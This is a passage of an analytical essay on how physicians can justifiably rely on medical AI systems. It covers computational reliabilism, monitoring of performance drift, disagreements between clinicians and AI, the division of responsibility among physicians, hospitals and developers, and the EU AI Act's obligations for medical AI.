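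The response does not explain how these competencies bear on the reliability indicators. One plausible reading is that they keep the evidence for reliability valid in a particular hospital. Past tests support belief in a new result only through an argument like this one:

1. In tests on a certain kind of case, 95% of the system's positive results were correct.
2. This patient, scanned on this machine in this hospital, is a case of that kind.
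3. So this positive result is probably correct.

Developers and regulators can establish step 1, but someone has to check step 2 when the system is used. A radiologist has reason to doubt step 2 if she notices that a scan is blurred, or that the patient is a child and the developers tested the system on adults. The 95% figure may still be correct, but it is no longer much evidence about this patient.

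Monitoring a system's outputs tests the same step over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the system overestimates the severity of cancers in that area. No radiologist could see this in a scan. Véliz and colleagues doubt that reliability indicators would reveal the resulting overtreatment, and say that only randomised trials could. Durán later counts clinical trials among the indicators, which answers part of the objection. But a trial completed before the factory closed would not reveal the overtreatment, so somebody has to keep monitoring the outputs.

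The number of cases this takes depends on how badly the system has deteriorated. Suppose it caught 90% of cancers in testing, and a hospital later finds that it missed 12 of 50 cancers. If the system still worked as tested, a result at least that bad would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so something has probably changed. A radiologist who sees only ten of those patients learns much less, because two or more misses in ten would occur about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. Monitoring can therefore support the case for reliability, but mostly when records are pooled. The response to reviewers leaves monitoring out of its list of what physicians need.

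Durán's own example of a system that may be reliable in one place but not another is less persuasive. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local clinicians' best judgement. Durán contrasts this with its success in the United States, but he also notes reports that many claims made for Watson were exaggerated. The disagreement with local doctors also does not show who was right.

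### Values inside the diagnosis

The division between believing and acting is less clear than the sepsis case suggests. Véliz and colleagues object that an algorithm that seems only to diagnose may contain judgements about what counts as a healthy or normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may also contain assumptions about pain or the value of a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can inspect them.

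Durán and Jongsma had partly anticipated the second worry. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments instead of naming one, and physicians to discuss the options with the patient. That doesn't help with a diagnosis that already contains a value judgement. A system that labels scans "positive" must use some cut-off, and a lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Whoever sets the cut-off has weighed missed cancers against false alarms before the physician sees the result. The distinction between belief and action still holds, but only if the physician knows the cut-off and can allow for it.

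Véliz and colleagues also wonder whether transparency would protect physicians from trusting algorithms too much. The evidence mentioned earlier suggests that it could instead increase this excessive trust, since practitioners may become worse at catching major errors when a model highlights explainability.

### Uncertainty and design publicity

Reliability is an average, but a physician needs to know about one patient. Suppose a system is right on 99% of clear images and 60% of unclear ones, and one image in ten is unclear. It is right about 95% of the time, but that figure is badly misleading for a patient whose image is unclear. In *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (Grote 2021), Thomas Grote addresses this problem with uncertainty quantification, which uses methods that estimate how uncertain a given output is.

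Durán and Jongsma accept the uncertainty score as a possible reliability indicator, and agree with Grote that it must work together with others. They describe it as external to the AI, which seems only partly right, because the system or a program attached to it calculates the score. The external evidence is a test showing that the system makes more mistakes when the score is high. Physicians must also be willing to act on such warnings. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma make a related point about people. They treat epistemic humility, the disposition to admit and share the limits of one's knowledge, as a condition for collaboration between humans and AI.

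Another commentator on the 2021 article applied an existing proposal called design publicity, under which developers disclose the values and goals behind a system, how they translated these into design requirements, how well the system performs, and how its outputs change after retraining. This form of transparency does not require revealing how the algorithm reaches its outputs. It fits computational reliabilism well, since a physician who knows how developers chose their training images can better judge whether her patient resembles the people in them. But disclosure does not prove that the system works, so hospitals would still need the test results.

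### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a deeper objection. An algorithm can be right almost always and still make an error so bad that people should stop regarding it as reliable. Such errors are too rare to change its success rate, so a theory based on frequency seems to miss them. Durán replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025), and the right response depends on the cause of the error:

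- If the error was a random fault, users can put it down to bad luck and keep their trust. If it recurs in independent runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system. Durán's example is a face-recognition system that fails when people start wearing masks.
- If an indicator was wrong from the start, users must replace it once a better one is available.
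- If an indicator was missing, the relevant community has to find the gap through debate and checking.

Rerunning the system to test for bad luck will not help much in radiology. Many image-reading networks return the same output for the same image, so they would repeat the error whatever its cause. Suspending trust is much more useful, since a hospital that replaces its scanners could stop relying on the system until it has tested the system on the new images.

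Durán comes closest to the article with Sand in the fourth case. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Durán attributes the error partly to physicians who failed to cross-check her history. He wants physicians to scrutinise outputs in critical cases such as this one, but not to check every output, which would defeat the purpose of the system. He calls this a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. In practice, physicians would have to prevent harm by recognising when an output needs a second look.

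The reply only partly answers Humphreys's objection. Durán explains when to keep, suspend or revise trust in an algorithm, but he relies on the relevant community to recognise which errors are serious. He offers no way to weigh one missed aggressive tumour against thousands of correct results.

### Reliability and the human user

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the theory locates reliability in the wrong place. A computer's output becomes a belief only after a person has interpreted it. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a belief through a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports this,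 since the same wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more often than very experienced ones.

Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán seems to grant the point in 2025 but doesn't develop it. The six competencies can be read as a first step toward developing it for radiology, because they describe what a user must know for the person and machine together to be reliable.

Their next criticism is that the definition sets no minimum rate of true beliefs. They argue that this minimum should rise with the ethical stakes, so that a cancer diagnosis needs a more reliable process than a trivial classification. Many philosophers resist letting practical stakes decide whether a belief is justified. Durán and Jongsma could reply that the stakes affect only whether the physician should act on the belief. The two views would then often give the same practical advice. On either view, a doctor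 who is told that a system is reliable still needs to know how reliable it must be for the decision at hand.

Schmidt and Blatt doubt that most users can assess reliability themselves, and want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists a system's main components, design choices and expected problems. Some transparency is therefore unavoidable, but it is owed to specialists rather than to every doctor. Certifiers should also examine how users are trained, because they would be certifying the person and the machine together. Certification would relieve physicians of judging the developer's tests, but they could not learn from a certificate issued before installation whether today's scan resembles the ones in those tests.

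## Whether physicians can carry these responsibilities

A radiologist cannot learn from any certificate what to do when she has judged a scan normal and the system has marked an abnormality on it. Ethicists call this a disagreement between clinician and AI, meaning only that the system's output differs from what the physician would have concluded or done.

### When the system agrees or disagrees

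The ethicists Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a simple rule in December 2021. If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, another physician must give a second opinion. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, set out the reasoning behind it:

1. A physician who goes against a colleague's opinion has more to justify than one whose colleague agrees.
2. Two physicians can deal with this by exchanging reasons until they find out where they differ.
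3. An opaque system can't exchange reasons, so the physician has to turn to another human.

Jongsma and Sand reject the first step. Two people can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a physician who treats an output as confirmation must be able to explain why it counts as confirmation. If disagreement requires a second human opinion because nobody can question the system, then agreement requires one too. A second physician would then have to look at every case, and AI would make diagnosis slower, which they consider a good reason to reject the rule.

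They are right that agreement needs a justification, but it doesn't follow that it needs the same remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physician answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a system 95%, and that their errors are independent:

| | Share of cases | Chance that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 81.5% | 99% |
| They disagree | 18.5% | 77% |

A second opinion can correct far more mistakes in cases of disagreement. The rule would send fewer than one case in five to a second physician, so a screening programme that now has two radiologists read every mammogram would still save a lot of work.

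This defence of the rule assumes that the physician and the system err independently, but often they don't. A difficult image can mislead both. If the physician saw the output first, automation bias may have produced the agreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases where both are wrong and the agreement makes the physician more confident in her mistake. A physician could guard against this by recording her own reading before she sees the output, but then the system can't save her time by directing her to the right spot.

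### A disputed treatment

Pozzi and colleagues turn from diagnosis to treatment with an imaginary case, written with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Up to 30% of people with an untreated embolism die, and the standard treatment is a blood thinner. But a blood thinner is risky for this patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. Clots this small also may not need treatment.

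PE-TER is a fictional system that performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. It recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is also worried about bleeding.

Pozzi and colleagues find problems with all three of the usual policies:

- **Defer to the system.** Claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, and accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. PE-TER can compare this patient with many others, but only Dr Parker has seen and talked to the patient.
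- **Overrule the system.** Many guidelines give humans the last word without explaining when they should use it. A doctor who overrules too readily loses the benefit of having the system.
- **Ask a second physician.** Treatment for an embolism has to start promptly, and the second physician may recommend yet another treatment.

Sand, Durán and Jongsma give weak evidence that overruling AI causes harm. They cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that research on similar medical cases is scarce. Breast-screening readers who dismissed cancers that AI had correctly flagged would have been a closer example.

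Pozzi and colleagues want physicians to ask where the disagreement comes from. Dr Parker may have evidence that PE-TER lacks. The two may also weigh the same evidence differently, such as an old bleed. Or the recommendations may reflect different values, since both are cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding. Depending on the source, she might look for more evidence, repeat a test or change the treatment. In this case, she might settle on a short course of blood thinner. They conclude that no standard protocol should cover all disagreements.

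The short course is less obviously sensible than Sand, Durán and Jongsma suggest. PE-TER could have recommended it but recommended the full dose instead, while Dr Parker preferred no drug. The short course may still be best once she has combined the evidence, but being halfway between the other two options is not a reason to choose it. Gathering more evidence also takes time, which was their objection to a second opinion.

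Their case against protocols is strong if a protocol fixes in advance whose judgement prevails when the physician and the system disagree. It is much weaker if the protocol only lists what the physician must check and write down, such as her own first judgement, what information the system had, and why she followed or rejected its advice. A physician who later has to defend her decision would probably be glad of such a protocol.

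### From a good record to one result

PE-TER's record gives Dr Parker a reason to believe its advice as long as she knows nothing else about the case. But she also knows that her own judgement differs. In the invented figures above, that disagreement alone lowers the system's chance of being right from 95% to 77%.

She also has a more specific reason for doubt. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, with stable, generally healthy people who did best on a full dose.

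Evidence that a system is generally reliable can therefore justify relying on a particular output by default, but evidence about the patient can override that default. If a radiologist sees nothing where the system has marked a tumour, and has no reason to think the scan unusual, the system is still more likely to be right than she is. She should at least order another test. Dr Parker has much better grounds than this radiologist for setting the advice aside.

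### How many cases monitoring takes

Sand and colleagues' warning against overburdening physicians matters most for the sixth competency they list, monitoring a system over time. They don't estimate how large this task is, but a standard sample-size calculation gives a rough idea.

Suppose a system found 90% of cancers in testing and now finds only 80%. A hospital wants a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size. The normal distribution gives the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 for these two requirements. The standard deviation of a single result (found or missed) is 0.3 at 90% and 0.4 at 80%, so the number of confirmed cancers needed is:

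((1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 85

If one person in 100 has cancer, the hospital needs about 8,500 scans to check for this fall. A radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would take about 20 months to collect them, and in that time the system would miss eight or nine more cancers than it should have. Ten radiologists who pooled their results would need two months, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to be discovered. To check for the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, they would need 85,000 scans.

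False alarms are much easier to track because most people screened are healthy. By the same method, detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% takes about 185 healthy patients, or two weeks' work for this radiologist. A physician may therefore notice by herself that a system has started to raise too many false alarms, but probably not that it has started to miss disease. She can report the errors she finds, but the hospital has to do the counting, and a small hospital will need to share data with others.

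### What physicians and patients expect

Writers disagree about who should organise this work. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that Jongsma co-authored, screened 1,298 records and included 58. Many of the writers it covers call for digital skills, and many also stress empathy and clinical judgement, but they give little concrete guidance on how physicians should acquire or use these competencies. Some want physicians to lead responsible use, while others want professional bodies and policymakers to lead it. Most hold that physicians remain responsible for decisions made with AI, though some tie liability to control, which could place it on the developer or the health system. The reviewers did not judge whether these views were valid, so the number of writers who hold a view is weak evidence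 that it is correct.

The review is more useful on physicians' time. Schuitmaker and colleagues point out that AI will free physicians to talk with patients only if physicians don't have to double-check its outputs, and that it could create more work instead. Many articles assume that it will free up this time.

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients at the University Hospital of Liège, then held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 physicians. One radiologist said that AI did not make reading scans faster. Another said that if radiologists must still supervise everything and bear the responsibility, "then it's not worth the money".

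The physicians in the study accepted that they are ultimately responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work. Patients also wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible, and they forgave physicians' errors more readily than AI's. In the survey, 45% were willing to use AI tools in their own diagnosis, 45% were unsure and 10% were unwilling.

Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, interviewed 20 physicians in Dutch hospitals and held two focus groups of 15 people, which also included hospital staff, policymakers and AI developers. The interviewed physicians insisted on keeping final responsibility but mostly expected AI to narrow their autonomy. Several worried that its outputs would become the norm, leaving them less room to deviate. If they are right, physicians will have the same responsibility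 with less freedom to decide. Few of the interviewees actively used AI in routine care, so these are largely expectations.

An older and larger survey suggests that physicians would rather share responsibility. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, from 2021 and early 2022. When asked who should answer for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 62.7% named physicians, 57.2% manufacturers and 36.7% hospitals. Respondents could name several parties, and at least 19.9% named both physicians and manufacturers.

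The Liège patients wanted, in large part, someone who could explain what had happened. A physician can do that even for an error she could not have prevented, so patients' wish for a responsible physician does not mean that she should carry all the blame.

Patients disagreed about whether physicians should tell them that AI was involved, and some physicians feared that doing so would only cause confusion. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether patients should also be told that the physician and the system disagreed. In Dr Parker's case there is a good argument for telling the patient, because the choice depends partly on whether they fear a clot or a bleed more.

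### Blame without control

Physicians have a serious complaint about how they are held responsible. In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues start from the traditional view that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge. A physician who makes the final decision seems to have control, but errors may have entered the system when developers collected the data, long before she used it. Ammeling and colleagues argue that a physician who has relied on the system with due care is not responsible for its data or development.

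At its strongest, the complaint goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control to prevent it and could have known of the danger.
2. Developers choose the training data, and hospitals often choose the system and decide how much time physicians have to check it.
3. Physicians can't inspect the system's reasoning, and even experienced and trained ones sometimes follow wrong outputs.
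4. So the power to override an output gives a physician less control than it appears to.
5. So it is unfair to blame her for an error that a careful colleague would also have missed.

Durán and Jongsma compare medical AI with MRI scanners, for which doctors already answer. The comparison shows that opacity alone does not excuse a physician, but it does not resolve the complaint above, because responsibility for a scanner is divided. The manufacturer is responsible for defects, the hospital for maintenance, and the radiologist for how she uses the scanner and reads the images. She would not normally take the blame for a hidden fault that nobody in her position could have noticed. If AI is like a scanner, physicians should not normally take the blame for such a fault in its software either.

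Dividing the six competencies in the same way gives a more realistic picture of what physicians can carry:

| Competency | What the physician can do | What she needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting uncertainty | Explain the result to the patient | Error rates for similar patients, from the developer |
| Judging outputs | Compare the output with symptoms and other tests | Enough time per case, from the hospital |
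| Knowing the input data | Judge the quality of this patient's scan | A description of the training data, from the developer |
| Watching her own skills | Practise without AI | Measurements of her unaided performance, from the hospital |
| Knowing the system's task | Look for diseases the system does not cover | A clear statement of what the system can detect, checked by the regulator |
| Monitoring | Report suspected errors | Pooled results and follow-up, from the hospital or a group of hospitals |

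If the others don't do their part, the physician can still refuse to rely on the system. This is a real responsibility, but it is hard to exercise when the hospital has paid for the system and expects her to use it.

### Law and professional guidance

The European Union's AI Act divides the work in a similar way. It treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, covers the organisations that use the systems, including hospitals. They must:

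- follow the instructions for use;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control suit the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

Several of the duties that Sand and colleagues gave to physicians thus become legal duties of hospitals under the Act. But Pozzi and colleagues complain that rules of this kind do not specify when a physician should override an output. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice can mislead even trained physicians.

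As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it postponed the starting date for such devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

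The amendment also allows limits on some requirements where medical device law already protects patients at least as well. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these limits can apply to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design rules on human oversight but not the hospitals' duties in Article 26.

Medical bodies ask more of physicians directly. Pozzi and colleagues quote 2024 American Medical Association guidance that calls for specified points in AI-influenced decisions at which qualified humans can intervene. In August 2026 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, announced an ethics paper in *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026). According to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), the College holds that physicians must develop new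 competencies in using AI, keep their clinical judgement independent, and work with hospitals and health systems to find and reduce bias. ICT Health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) adds that the College warns against letting dependence on AI erode physicians' abilities.

These demands are similar to those of Sand and colleagues, but the College also wants institutions to take responsibility. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), it calls for local governance throughout a system's life, with duties of transparency, disclosure and fairness that increase with the clinical risk. Hospitals could also match the demands on physicians' time to the risk, requiring an independent first reading for a possible cancer but not for a routine measurement.
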